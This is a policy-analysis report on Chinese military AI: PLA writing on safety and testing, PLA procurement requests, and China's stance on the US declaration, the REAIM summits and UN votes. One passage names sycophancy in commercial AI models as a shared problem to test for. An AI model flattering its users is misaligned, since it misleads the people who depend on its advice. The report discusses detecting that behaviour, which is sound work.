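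Writers at the military academies combine caution with urgency, sometimes in the same article. In the PLA Daily article *人工智能重塑现代战争指挥保障体系*, Li Jianping and Ji Fengzhu (2026) of the PLA's National Defense University described how AI is changing command support in foreign armed forces. They warned that when algorithms assess the results of strikes, their speed magnifies the consequences of a misjudgement, so human review and a traceable chain of responsibility must develop at the same pace. In their closing paragraph, they stressed keeping up with trends in military AI and moving data faster.

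Li and Ji also treated foreign weapons unevenly. They noted the controversy over Israel's use of AI to generate target lists in Gaza and called for vigilance about Japan's plans for an "AI staff officer", but were less critical of Russian attack drones. They wrote that operators need only set an area and some constraints before the drones search for and attack targets on their own, and that this saves manpower. They raised no question about human control of these drones, although the drones are the clearest case of autonomous attack in the article.

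The word "safety" is also hard to interpret in Chinese sources. Bresnick notes that *anquan* can mean either safety or security, and that he had to choose between them from context. *莫让“AI帮手”成泄密缺口* (He and Chen 2026), a PLA Daily report on an armed police unit in Guangxi, illustrates the problem. A soldier who wanted an AI app to improve his running was about to type in his unit's training standards and assessment rules when his platoon leader stopped him. The unit now issues an "AI safety" card with questions for soldiers to consider before using such apps, and it appoints soldiers to promote AI safety. A count of Chinese articles that mention "AI safety" would include this report, though it is about leaked secrets and contains nothing about checking whether the app's advice is right.

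### What the PLA asks companies to build

Procurement documents can be better evidence of what the PLA wants than articles, because purchases require spending money. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, drew on more than 9,000 public AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA issued in 2023 and 2024. They found the requests using keywords and a language model, translated them automatically, and then reviewed a large subset by hand, checking the original Chinese. Their report covers command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence, surveillance and targeting.

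The PLA has asked for AI tools to help officers make decisions, including tools that predict world events from news and social media, suggest how to respond, and combine data from many sensors to find targets. Probasco and colleagues think such tools matter especially to the PLA because it distrusts its own officers' judgement. Lim makes a similar argument about Xi, who has removed most of his experienced commanders while the army invests in machines that might make up for their loss. Both arguments are hard to reconcile with PLA Daily's assurance that the commander's judgement is the final safeguard.

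Few of the requests that Probasco and colleagues describe include any test or measure of performance, and the most exact ones concern cameras.

| What the PLA requested | Tests or performance requirements described |
|---|---|
| Facial recognition and security cameras | Fewer than one erroneous capture in 10 million; up to 97% accuracy from a picture of the side of a face |
| A deepfake detector | Three benchmark data sets |
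| Encryption tools | AI that stress-tests encryption methods; tests of algorithms meant to resist quantum computers |
| A system to control more than 80 aircraft at once | A range of over 200 miles |
| Target recognition | Data quality, in some requests |
| Tools that predict events and suggest plans | None |

The PLA set an error rate for a face-recognition camera at a gate, so it evidently can write measurable requirements. Yet the study describes no error rate for software that might advise a general, and no request for a service to test such software. The comparison is a little unfair because a face match is much easier to score than a military plan, but a tool that is hard to score needs more testing before anyone relies on it.

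One innocent explanation is that the PLA may test these tools in its own centres or set the requirements in classified documents. Another is that many requests may have been for prototypes, as their small budgets and deadlines of three to six months suggest. Trying out a prototype is a kind of test that shows whether a tool is useful in routine use, though it is unlikely to reveal how the tool fails in a crisis.

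Probasco and colleagues also left most requests about robots and autonomous vehicles for later reports, and those may include requests for drone testing. The PLA's documents are no longer online and the report does not cite them individually, so outsiders can't check for requests the researchers may have missed. The study is therefore only weak evidence that the PLA neglects testing, but it contains no sign that the PLA has bought the better tests the engineers call for.

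### The gap between concern and cooperation

None of this writing contains a proposal to work with the United States on testing military AI. Bresnick recommends that the two countries discuss standards for testing and evaluation, limits on AI in nuclear command, and confidence-building measures. Probasco and colleagues recommend talks on the responsible use of decision tools, which might eventually produce minimum technical standards. Both recommendations come from the American researchers, who do not attribute them to any Chinese author.

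Bresnick records no proposals for foreign exchanges, but this is limited evidence that Chinese military authors don't make them. He logged recommendations for improving China's own military AI, so he might not have recorded a suggestion about exchanges. Some of his sources do discuss international rules, and Niu and Wang's article is about arms control for autonomous weapons. Senior Colonel Zhou Bo's 2020 article on confidence-building measures shows that an officer can propose cooperation with Washington in print. Civilian scholars who meet Americans in unofficial dialogues go further. But no PLA engineer or test specialist in these sources says that China would benefit from comparing methods with the Americans.

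Such a specialist might not see much benefit. Chinese authors already study American military AI closely, because the Pentagon and its contractors publish so much about it. Wang Jiedong and Dong Qiangjian, for example, drew lessons for China from American difficulties in getting uncrewed systems to work together. The United States would probably learn more than China from an exchange of process documents, and authors who believe the PLA is behind would not want to reveal where its tests fall short. Fear of escalation may not change their minds either. CSET's summary of Bresnick's opinion article describes China as taking more military risks while remaining reluctant to manage crises with the United States responsibly.

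Sycophancy may be the easiest subject for testing this reluctance. It affects commercial models in both countries, so officers could compare ways of detecting it without revealing anything about a weapon. An American delegation could also quote the Central Military Commission's newspaper on why sycophancy matters.

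## The 2023 US declaration on military AI and the charge of containment

Since 2023 China has had an open invitation to join a group of governments that compare how they test and supervise military AI, but it has not joined. The group formed around the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which Bonnie Jenkins, then the US under secretary of state for arms control, announced in The Hague on 16 February 2023. The declaration is non-binding and provides for no inspections. States that endorse it agree to apply ten measures to their own armed forces. Among other things, senior officials should oversee the uses of AI with the gravest consequences, developers should define each system's purpose, and testers should check rigorously that the system serves it safely throughout its service life. Operators should be able to switch off a system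 that behaves in unintended ways.

The February version also committed states to involve people in any use of nuclear weapons, according to Defense One's *US Woos Other Nations for Military-AI Ethics Pact* (2023). The version that governments endorsed in November omitted that clause. Wang reported on the first large group of endorsers that month in *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*. China is not among the endorsers, which the Trump administration numbered at 58 as of March 2025 in its submission to the UN Secretary-General, *Artificial Intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace*.

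### How China explained its absence

Chinese officials have said very little about the declaration. At the summit where Jenkins announced it, China's representative, Tan Jian, kept to general points. He repeated the 2021 position paper's complaints about military advantage, hegemony and technology barriers, and urged countries to work through the UN. CGTN's *China urges unity of all nations for 'responsible' use of military AI* (2023), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster, even reported Jenkins's offer to work with "any country". The criticism it included of the American text came from Human Rights Watch and a Dutch university, which wanted something stricter.

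On 30 November 2023, about two weeks after the 45 countries joined, a reporter asked the defence ministry spokesman Wu Qian about a possible agreement with Washington to limit military AI. Wu called on major countries to be prudent and offered exchanges with all parties, China Military Online reported, but he did not mention the declaration. The analysts in Wang's article thought that China was more interested in multilateral talks than in limiting its own military options. China's preference for large forums is well documented, but it is less plausible that China was worried about its options, because the declaration rules out very few.

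Chinese scholars have been more direct. Five weeks after the declaration's launch, Tsinghua CISS published Zhu Rongsheng and Su Shi's *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向* (2023), on trends in global AI security governance. The article does not name the declaration but responds to the press briefing at which American officials presented it. A Pentagon official had told Defense One that neither China nor Russia had publicly stated how it ensured its military AI was safe. Zhu and Su called this an attempt to stigmatize China along ideological lines. They acknowledged that the United States had better technology, more management experience and more use in combat, and said it would therefore naturally write rules sooner than other countries, including its allies. In their view, the official ignored this and made cooperation harder.

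Zhu and Su also complained more broadly that the United States and Europe use "soft rules", meaning non-binding principles, to build their own advantage and form "small circles" that exclude China. One of their examples was the AI principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019. They wrote that these principles largely matched an American executive order and that the G20 then adopted them. They also suspected that technologically strong countries prefer rules about behaviour to limits on weapons because they want to secure their lead first. The declaration does regulate behaviour without banning any weapons, but China's own proposed ban on autonomous weapons would also cover almost none.

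### The argument in steps

Together with Chinese objections to export controls, these complaints form an argument that the United States uses safety rules to contain China, meaning to hold back its rise:

1. The United States leads in military AI and has the most experience of using it.
2. It writes rules that match what its own forces already do.
3. It gathers allies behind the rules, so that any country outside them looks irresponsible.
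4. Meanwhile, it restricts China's access to advanced chips in order to keep its lead.
5. An American invitation to share safety practice is therefore probably a way to fix that lead, or to learn about Chinese weapons.

None of the Chinese authors discussed here sets out the whole argument, and they mostly leave the conclusion implicit.

### Xiao Qian on the security dilemma

The most developed account in English is by Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua CISS, in a reply to Sisson from November 2025. Xiao starts from the security dilemma, which the political scientist John Herz proposed in 1950. No authority stands above states to protect them, so each has to guess what the others intend. When one state arms itself out of fear, its rivals become afraid and arm as well, and all end up less secure.

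Xiao finds the same pattern in AI. No binding treaty covers the technology, and no world body is in charge of it. American policymakers grew wary as China launched its "Made in China 2025" industrial plan and invested heavily in high technology. They tightened export controls, screened investments, put Chinese firms on a trade blacklist and formed technology alliances with like-minded countries. Beijing saw these measures as an effort to contain its AI development, preserve American hegemony and deny China its right to technological progress.

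Xiao extended the analysis to rules in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026), writing that the US-led AI framework is widely seen in China as an exclusive system of rules and alliances. Each government asks whether any cooperative proposal would help the other side. Xiao adds in *Beyond the AI Race* that when trust is this low, even a well-meant proposal can look like a strategic move. This would explain why China might decline a document that could do it little harm.

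The security dilemma and the charge of containment are different explanations. A security dilemma can arise when both governments only want to be safe and misread each other, whereas containment means that Washington intends to hold China back. Openness about test methods might reduce misreading, but it would change little if Washington's aim is containment. Xiao presents containment as China's perception and doesn't say whether the perception is correct. The account is also lopsided, because most of the competitive measures in it are American and it omits the PLA's intelligentization.

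Qi Haotian (2026) of Peking University rejects the label in an essay for Tsinghua CISS. He argues that both countries want to use new technology to change the situation in their favour, not merely protect what they have, and that this could be worse than a security dilemma. His view seems closer to the evidence, since PLA authors write about AI as a chance to overtake the United States. It also implies that reassurance alone would not end the rivalry.

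Xiao also writes that Western governments tend to think rules and transparency gradually create trust, while Chinese diplomats more often treat trust as a precondition for cooperation. If so, the declaration proposed rules and transparency before establishing the trust that Beijing needed to cooperate. But a government that doesn't want to disclose anything can also say that trust must come first, and American officials can't easily tell which is the case.

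### What American documents support

The Trump administration told the UN that the United States was the global leader in civilian AI and that its approach to military AI was the "gold standard".

The declaration's rules fit American practice. Defense One reported that they built on the Pentagon's own guidelines, and *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note for the American Society of International Law, traced them to existing policy, including the Pentagon's newly updated directive on autonomous weapons. The United States therefore had little to change, but it had also accepted such measures for its own forces before recommending them to others. China could endorse all ten measures without giving up a weapon, ending a programme or sharing test results.

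A stronger version of the charge is that rigorous testing would slow the PLA more than the US military, because the PLA is short of the data, test sites and specialists that testing requires. PLA engineers do complain of such shortages, but they also want China to fix them, so following the declaration would mean doing roughly what the PLA's own specialists already recommend.

The evidence on allies is mixed. At the press briefing, American officials said they wanted endorsers from Asia and Latin America and "not just a NATO buy-in". They partly succeeded, as CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) lists Libya and Singapore among the endorsers. Working groups set up in March 2024 had chairs from Austria and Bahrain as well as Canada, Portugal and the United States, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of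 AI* (2024). This is a broader group than the one Zhu and Su describe.

Yet the same officials said they hoped to highlight a "contrast" with the "more opaque policies" of Russia and China. They were criticizing Beijing while inviting it to join. They launched the declaration on the last day of a summit hosted by the Netherlands and South Korea, which probably surprised the organizers, according to the European Leadership Network.

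American experts have since given the Chinese argument more support. In Breaking Defense's *To compete with China on military AI, US should set the standards* (November 2025), three CNAS researchers argued that Washington should shape the norms and "seize an advantage" to pressure Beijing, while also talking with China about shared risks. CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023) had recommended, in a single list, constraining China's progress in military AI, spreading norms of responsible use, and negotiating confidence-building measures with Beijing. CNAS is not the US government, but the three researchers include former White House and Pentagon officials, and a Chinese reader could reasonably think the items on the list are connected.

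Comparing China's responses to the American declaration and the summit's own call to action can't show whether China objected to the declaration's sponsor or its level of detail. China endorsed the call to action in The Hague on the day it was offered the declaration, so it does not reject every non-binding text that Washington supports. But the declaration was also more detailed. Perry World House (2026), a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, quotes the US aim of defining irresponsible behaviour "in far more granular detail".

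The restrictions on chips are real too. Washington imposed broad controls on sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, four months before it launched the declaration, but endorsing the declaration would not have affected China's supply of chips. "Winning the AI race" is also a stated American aim, as Xiao says, but the phrase comes from the AI Action Plan that the Trump administration released in July 2025. It is good evidence of what Washington wants now, but it can't show why Biden's officials wrote a declaration on testing more than two years earlier.

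The argument's conclusion is therefore weaker than most of the steps leading to it. The United States competes with China by writing rules and tries to slow China's progress in AI, but it would gain little intelligence from this group. The State Department described the group's activities as sharing best practices, holding expert exchanges and helping countries with less capacity. Kahl's warning that transparency can raise fears of espionage applies much more to agreements that inspectors would have to verify.

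China may have a simpler reason to stay out. The Pentagon publishes many of its policies on testing and autonomy, so Chinese specialists can get most of the benefit of joining just by reading them. If China joined, other members could ask how the PLA tests its own systems.

### Chinese authors who accept the content

Some Chinese scholars see little wrong with the declaration's content. Qi neutrally describes the declaration and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons as ways to keep military AI lawful and reduce accidents and unintended escalation. He writes that China's positions do not fundamentally conflict in spirit with the American principles of "responsible AI". He does not attack the United States, which sponsored the declaration, or explain why China has not joined it.

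Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao, two civilian scholars in Shanghai, are much more hostile to Washington. In *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* (2025), an article on American military AI and strategic stability, they accuse the United States of using AI to seek absolute military superiority. But they also suggest that the two countries jointly commit to strict testing and verification of relevant weapons, so that the weapons behave as expected in every likely use. Their proposal closely resembles the declaration's measure on testing and goes further than anything PLA engineers have proposed in print.

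Ding and Jiang also want China to gain more say over international rules so that it can constrain the United States, which is what Chinese critics accuse Washington of doing to China. This suggests that they object less to testing rules than to who writes them, though neither they nor Qi says outright that China would accept the declaration from another sponsor.

### US policy in 2026 and the Chinese argument

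The Trump administration has kept the declaration but shows less interest in its principles. In a 2025 submission to the UN, the administration cited the ten measures approvingly and called the group of endorsers a forum for practical steps. It also opposed any new UN regulatory process and dismissed "meaningful human control" as a political slogan. China insists in its official papers on human control of relevant weapons, so the two countries may increasingly disagree about substance as well as about US sponsorship of the declaration.

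The AI strategy that the US Department of War released in January 2026 mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle, according to Just Security, a law and policy website. The strategy calls for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism", and its only limit on the use of AI is that it be lawful. Washington does not appear to have renounced the declaration, but a Chinese official could fairly ask whether the Pentagon still follows the measures the State Department once asked Beijing to adopt.

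Chinese scholars have noticed the change. Lu and Cai (2025), in *特朗普2.0时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段*, a study of AI rivalry in Trump's second term, describe American AI policy as "de-ethicized", with more systematic sanctions and rebuilt alliances. Cai Cuihong and Wang Yibo's *从技术到权力* (2026) cites research that finds American strategy more confrontational and less concerned with governance. This shift makes it harder for these scholars to object that Washington uses ethics to constrain China, though they can now object that it no longer constrains itself. The part of the argument about chips and the race is unaffected. Cai Cuihong and Wang Biye (2025), in *美国对华科技竞争“战争化”策略*, maintain that American technology policy towards China has not changed at its core under either party.

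The American retreat also offers a rough test of the containment argument. If Beijing objected mainly to rules written in Washington, it should have found it easier to endorse a text that Washington did not support. The United States did not support the declaration at the A Coruña summit in February 2026, but China did not endorse it either.

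## China at the three summits on responsible military AI

The A Coruña summit was the third in the REAIM series, which the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023. Each summit produced a non-binding text for governments to endorse. China endorsed only the first text, while the United States endorsed the first two. Comparing the three texts therefore reveals more about China's motives than China's absence from the American declaration alone.

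### Who endorsed what

| Summit | Text | States attending | States endorsing | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | Over 80 | 57 a month later | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 96 | 61 | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 85 | 35 at the close, later 45 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

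China signed the document at the 2023 summit in The Hague, though some news reports say otherwise. Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, wrote for Reuters that around 60 nations, "excluding China", had endorsed a document at the two earlier summits. That is true only of the Seoul summit. Sterling (2023), in *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI*, also for Reuters, had reported from The Hague that both countries signed, and CGTN told its own audience the same. A month later, Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023) counted 57 endorsing states, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia, which the organizers had not invited.

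Endorsing the Call to Action committed China to little. The Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Endorsing Countries and Territories* (2023) says that the countries on its list want responsible military AI higher on the political agenda.

The records for the later summits are clearer. *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024) reports 61 supporters for the Seoul text, and *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada) lists China among 30 countries that attended but did not endorse it. The host's own list of endorsers for the A Coruña summit, *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), has grown to 45 names and includes neither China nor the United States. It includes Pakistan, one of China's closest partners, so support was not limited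 to countries friendly to the United States.

### What the Chinese delegates said

In The Hague, Tan Jian complained about hegemony and technology barriers and defended China's record. According to CGTN, he said China had already submitted two proposals to the UN, one on regulating military AI and the other on strengthening its ethical governance.

Ma Shengkun, a deputy director-general of the foreign ministry's arms control department, led the delegation in Seoul. According to Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (2024), he urged the major powers to respect other countries' security concerns and avoid misperception. He also encouraged all countries to assess risks, train personnel and manage AI systems by grade. Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said afterwards that other parties had received China's principles well. The newspaper complained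 that Reuters and other foreign media had "hyped" China's decision not to back the Blueprint, but did not deny or explain the decision.

Li Chijiang, who held the same rank in the same department, led the delegation in A Coruña. According to the ministry's readout, relayed by Geopolitechs, he said China would continue intelligentization while staying out of any AI arms race and keeping its policy transparent. He also said China was already using military AI in peacekeeping and humanitarian work, and he promised more exchanges and "practical cooperation" with all countries. The readout includes no explanation of why China declined the summit's text.

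A deputy director-general probably lacks the authority to change the position he delivers. That rank was also low for the Seoul summit, where South Korea's foreign minister chaired the main government session, a ministerial roundtable, and the country's defence minister gave the keynote speech. Other countries, however, may have sent officials no more senior than Ma. China put a diplomat in charge both times, which suggests that it came to state principles rather than to discuss how the PLA tests its systems.

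China's speeches at the three summits did not indicate which text it would accept. Ma and Li both presented the five principles that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs set out in its April 2025 submission to the UN: prudence, a people-centred approach, AI for good, agile governance and multilateralism. Tan's speech was no friendlier than theirs, but he gave it at the only summit where China endorsed the resulting text.

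### How the texts changed

REAIM's Call to Action (2023) has 25 points, most of which use the verbs "recognise", "stress" or "invite". The Blueprint, in REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), adds principles for responsible use and commits its endorsers to discussing how to apply them. REAIM's Pathways text (2026) has separate recommendations for what states should do at home and with one another.

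| Subject | Call to Action, 2023 | Blueprint for Action, 2024 | Pathways to Action, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear decisions | Nothing | People should keep control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. | Nothing |
| Testing | Adopting AI too early, without enough testing, may cause harm. | States will discuss rigorous test protocols and verification. | States should write testing requirements into doctrine and procurement, and tie each system to the uses for which they have tested it. |
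| Risk assessment | States see a need for it. | Safeguards should reduce the risk of malfunctions, and states should develop measures to reduce risk. | States should consider assessments before deployment and update them regularly. |
| Information sharing | States should exchange good practices and lessons learned. | The same, with consultations and confidence-building measures. | States should share policies and methods of risk assessment, hold tabletop exercises, explore visits to facilities and consider crisis communication. |
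| US-led initiatives | None named | Lists the US Political Declaration among several initiatives. | None named; cites UN resolutions and the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. |

The entries on testing differ most in what an army would have to do. Suppose the PLA buys software for a drone swarm and tests it over open country. Under the Call to Action, the PLA would only have to agree that too little testing is dangerous. Under the Pathways text, it should record that it has tested the swarm for open country, and a commander who wanted to fly the swarm over a city should ask for new tests first. A foreign diplomat could then ask a Chinese diplomat whether the PLA keeps such records.

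The Pathways text still requires little of governments. Its confidence-building measures are voluntary, and it calls for states to share methods and explore visits only where that is consistent with national security, so a government could endorse it and continue to disclose nothing.

The nuclear clause in the Blueprint covers more than the decision to launch. It would also require people to stay in control of early warning, because software that sorts satellite images for signs of a missile attack helps to "inform" that decision. Two months after Seoul, Xi agreed with President Biden on a narrower sentence about the decision to use nuclear weapons. China evidently did not object to the basic principle, but it may well have objected to the longer wording. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* treated the nuclear pledge as the most notable thing China declined in Seoul. The clause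 did not deter the United States, which endorsed the Blueprint, or France and Britain, which DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* lists among the signatories.

### Why China stopped endorsing

Neither delegation's published statement explains the change. Jin Liang, a Beijing Daily reporter, gave the fullest Chinese account in an article that Geopolitechs summarized. Jin wrote that China doubted vague principles such as "responsible use" and saw nothing in the A Coruña text to offset the advantage of countries that developed the technology early. He also wrote that China is catching up quickly and needs room for its own research and deployment.

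Jin's complaint about vagueness does not fit the record well, because China endorsed the vaguest of the three texts and declined the two more precise ones. His point about room to develop fits much better. But Jin is a journalist, and the ministry has not adopted his reasons.

People outside China who were involved in the summits also noticed that the texts were becoming more demanding. Lee's *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out* reports that government representatives in Seoul called the Blueprint more action-oriented than its predecessor. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the A Coruña process, told Waldersee that some countries were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies even in a non-binding document. She was not speaking about China in particular. By the close of the A Coruña summit, 50 of the 85 countries present had not signed.

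Chinese officials recommend much of the same content, which makes this explanation harder to accept. In Seoul, Ma called for risk assessment and training but declined a text that asked for safeguards and training. Most likely, Beijing is comfortable with such measures in its own general wording, but less so with a checklist that other governments drafted and could later use to question the PLA. This is an inference from China's actions, and no Chinese official has explained them this way.

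American influence is a popular explanation for China's decision not to endorse the Blueprint in Seoul. American and NATO documents already used the term "responsible AI", and Zhu and Su argued in March 2023 that building a vocabulary around it would help a country dominate the rules. Their article mentions that over 60 countries had endorsed the Call to Action but not that China was one of them. Still, China had endorsed the Call to Action even though the United States launched its own declaration at the same summit. Unlike the Call to Action, the Blueprint named the US declaration, but only in a list that also included the Geneva talks and UN bodies.

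The choice of hosts is an even weaker explanation for China's later refusal to endorse. The Netherlands and South Korea, both US allies, ran the first summit as well as the later ones, and China endorsed the text of the first, in The Hague. Britain, Kenya and Singapore joined them as co-hosts in Seoul, which broadened the group of sponsors.

Worsening relations between Washington and Beijing are a more plausible cause, but the timing doesn't fit well. China endorsed the Call to Action twelve days after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, and six months after Beijing cancelled or suspended several military and other talks over Taiwan. By September 2024, when China first declined to endorse, relations were mixed. The two militaries were talking again, although China had halted arms control talks that July. In A Coruña, China's refusal could hardly have been a snub to Washington,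 because the United States also refused to endorse.

Another explanation is that China no longer needed the summits once the UN took up military AI. But the General Assembly's first resolution on the subject came three months after the Seoul summit, so it can't have caused China's first refusal. China might have expected the resolution, because Asia Business Daily reported that South Korea planned to take the Blueprint's contents to the General Assembly. However, China already preferred the UN in 2023, when it endorsed the Call to Action.

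RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from a Singapore research school, also rejects the UN explanation for A Coruña, because the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the UN resolutions to carry the summits' ideas to more countries. The UN process may still have made A Coruña easier to skip, since a government can prefer one forum to another even when the same countries propose the texts in both, and China has long wanted such rules to come from the UN. China has also kept taking part at the UN, where its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, addressed informal exchanges on military AI in June 2026, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).

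The 2026 result suggests that China objected mainly to the more demanding text. American support, the nuclear clause and the mention of the US declaration were all likely irritants in Seoul, but all three were gone by 2026. If any one of them had been decisive in Seoul, China should have found the 2026 text easier to accept. Meanwhile, the recommendations on testing and information sharing had become more detailed.

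The test is imperfect because the American refusal also made it easier for China to refuse. In Seoul, China declined to endorse a text that the United States, Britain and France had endorsed. In A Coruña, the United States, the other leading military AI power, also declined, so Chinese diplomats had little reason to fear being singled out. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Waldersee that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", meaning that each would benefit from shared restrictions but feared limiting itself while its adversaries did not. That may partly explain why both powers declined in 2026, but it doesn't explain Seoul, where China could have matched the American endorsement.

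The United States and China may also have had different reasons. The Trump administration was turning away from principles of this kind, while Li was still praising multilateral rules. Attendees told Waldersee that uncertainty about relations between the United States and Europe had made some countries reluctant to sign anything jointly, but that uncertainty would not have mattered to China.

China declined the text, but Chinese experts still discussed its subject. CISS's *Xiao Qian Invited to Attend the Third REAIM Summit* (2026) reports that Xiao spoke in A Coruña on a panel about confidence-building measures for military AI, alongside Lauren Kahn of Georgetown's CSET and a retired Indian general. Xiao presented China's positions on managing risk and described what the unofficial dialogue with American experts had achieved. The tabletop exercises in the Pathways text resemble the scenario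 workshops that China supported in its 2022 working paper, and Beijing could join an exercise without endorsing anything else in the document.

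## China's votes and proposals on military AI at the United Nations

China declined to endorse the last two summit texts on military AI but still takes part in UN discussions of the subject. Draft resolutions go first to the First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes all 193 member states, and then to the General Assembly. The resolutions are not binding, but the General Assembly can use them to request reports and convene meetings.

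### How China and the United States voted

The General Assembly has voted on resolutions on three subjects. A series on autonomous weapons began in 2023. The Netherlands and South Korea, which founded the REAIM summits, introduced another series on military AI in general. In 2025, Mexico introduced a resolution on AI in nuclear command.

| Subject and date of the Assembly's vote | For–against–abstaining | China | United States |
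|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 (78/241) | 152–4–11 | Abstained | For |
| Autonomous weapons, 2024 (79/62) | 166–3–15 | Abstained | For |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 164–6–7 | Abstained | Against |
| Military AI, 2024 (79/239) | 159–2–5 | Probably for | For |
| Military AI, 2025 (80/58) | 167–5–5 | For | Against |
| AI in nuclear command, 2025 (80/23) | 118–9–44 | Not against, probably abstained | Against |

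Some of the Chinese entries are inferences. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists all ten states that opposed the 2025 military AI resolution or abstained on it, and China isn't one of them. Chinese delegates voted on other texts at the same meeting, so they almost certainly voted for this resolution. The 2024 entry is less certain because it is based on China's response to that year's resolution's request for views and its support for the 2025 resolution. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States voted for the 2024 resolution and against the 2025 one.

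In autumn 2026, 163 states apparently backed another resolution on autonomous weapons, according to *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, an announcement by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots. The total was close to the previous year's, but it doesn't show how China or the United States voted.

In 2025, the United States switched from supporting the resolution on autonomous weapons to opposing it, while China abstained for the third year running. China would have had reason to vote in favour if it mainly wanted to oppose Washington, so its votes are not simply a reaction to the US position.

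China is willing to vote against resolutions that most states support. At the same meeting in December 2025, it was one of only five states to oppose a resolution on nuclear disarmament, which 147 supported. Its abstentions on autonomous weapons therefore look like a deliberate middle position, milder than the opposition of Russia and, since 2025, the United States.

China abstained in 2025 when the UN General Assembly asked the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to finish the elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons, "with a view to future negotiations". The request was very close to China's own position. China calls the CCW the most appropriate place for this work and says it would support a legal instrument when conditions are ripe.

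China may have abstained because it wants to keep its narrow definition of an unacceptable weapon and didn't want to endorse talks that might produce a wider one, though no Chinese explanation of vote confirms this. A weaker explanation is that China objected to the Assembly drawing the subject away from Geneva. Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* reports that in 2024 the Assembly called for consultations in New York the following year, but China had already abstained in 2023, before the Assembly created those talks.

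China was the only one of the five recognized nuclear powers that did not vote against Mexico's text on nuclear weapons. The Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" of the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. This covers much more than the decision to launch, the subject of Xi's agreement with Biden. Mexico told the committee that its draft had no budgetary implications and created no new mechanism (United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025)), so cost can't have been the objection.

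China probably did not vote for it either. Egypt complained afterwards that nuclear-weapon states "still elected to turn their back", according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). An abstention would fit China's remarks and votes. China accepts that people should make the decision, but seems reluctant to let others define which of its systems the principle covers.

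### What China tells the committee

China did not explain its vote on military AI before the committee acted in November 2025, although Belarus, Russia and Iran explained theirs. Its general statements are the closest substitute for an explanation. In October, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs told the committee that military AI poses "huge risks" and called on countries to show restraint. Ambassador Shen (2025), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian at the Thematic Debate*, warned of militarization and "bloc confrontation" in cyberspace, and accused an unnamed country of using cybersecurity to suppress others.

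These statements are consistent with a vote for talks about military AI, but they do not explain why China accepted this particular text. According to the United Nations' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), Russia objected that the draft promoted an "exclusively Western approach" based on responsible use, and that it favoured the REAIM summits. Iran called the idea of responsible application ambiguous. Mexico voted for the resolution but complained that states had never agreed on what "responsible" means.

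Chinese writers have made the same complaints as Russia about the REAIM summits. Yet China voted for a resolution that, according to Russia, contained the disputed vocabulary and favourable references to REAIM. China may have abstained on individual paragraphs, as several states did, but its vote still weakens the theory that Beijing can't accept the word "responsible".

The resolution placed much lighter demands on the PLA than the A Coruña text did. Its main new element was a three-day meeting, whereas under the A Coruña text, states should write testing requirements into doctrine and procurement. China's support for the resolution but not the A Coruña text may therefore have as much to do with their content as with the resolution being a UN document.

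### Why Beijing prefers the UN

China has the same formal standing at the UN as the United States and its allies. Every member has one vote in the General Assembly and can join the open consultations on a draft, whereas the summit hosts led the drafting of the REAIM texts. The difference is smaller in practice. The Netherlands acknowledged that it had discussed the 2025 resolution "in smaller groups" as well as in open consultations, and Mexico criticized references to talks among like-minded countries.

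China can be outvoted in the UN General Assembly, where each state has one vote. When the Assembly's First Committee held 14 votes on disputed paragraphs of the military AI resolution, the objectors lost all of them. A state that wants to block rules it opposes needs a forum that decides by consensus.

That may be why China so strongly supports two such forums in Geneva, the CCW and the Conference on Disarmament. The Conference last produced a treaty text in the 1990s. In *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Disarmament Machinery* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025), Chinese diplomats called the Conference the "single multilateral disarmament negotiating forum". They acknowledged that its working groups had failed to agree on substantive reports that year, but praised the discussions as "in-depth and professional". This praise suggests that China is in no hurry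 for rules.

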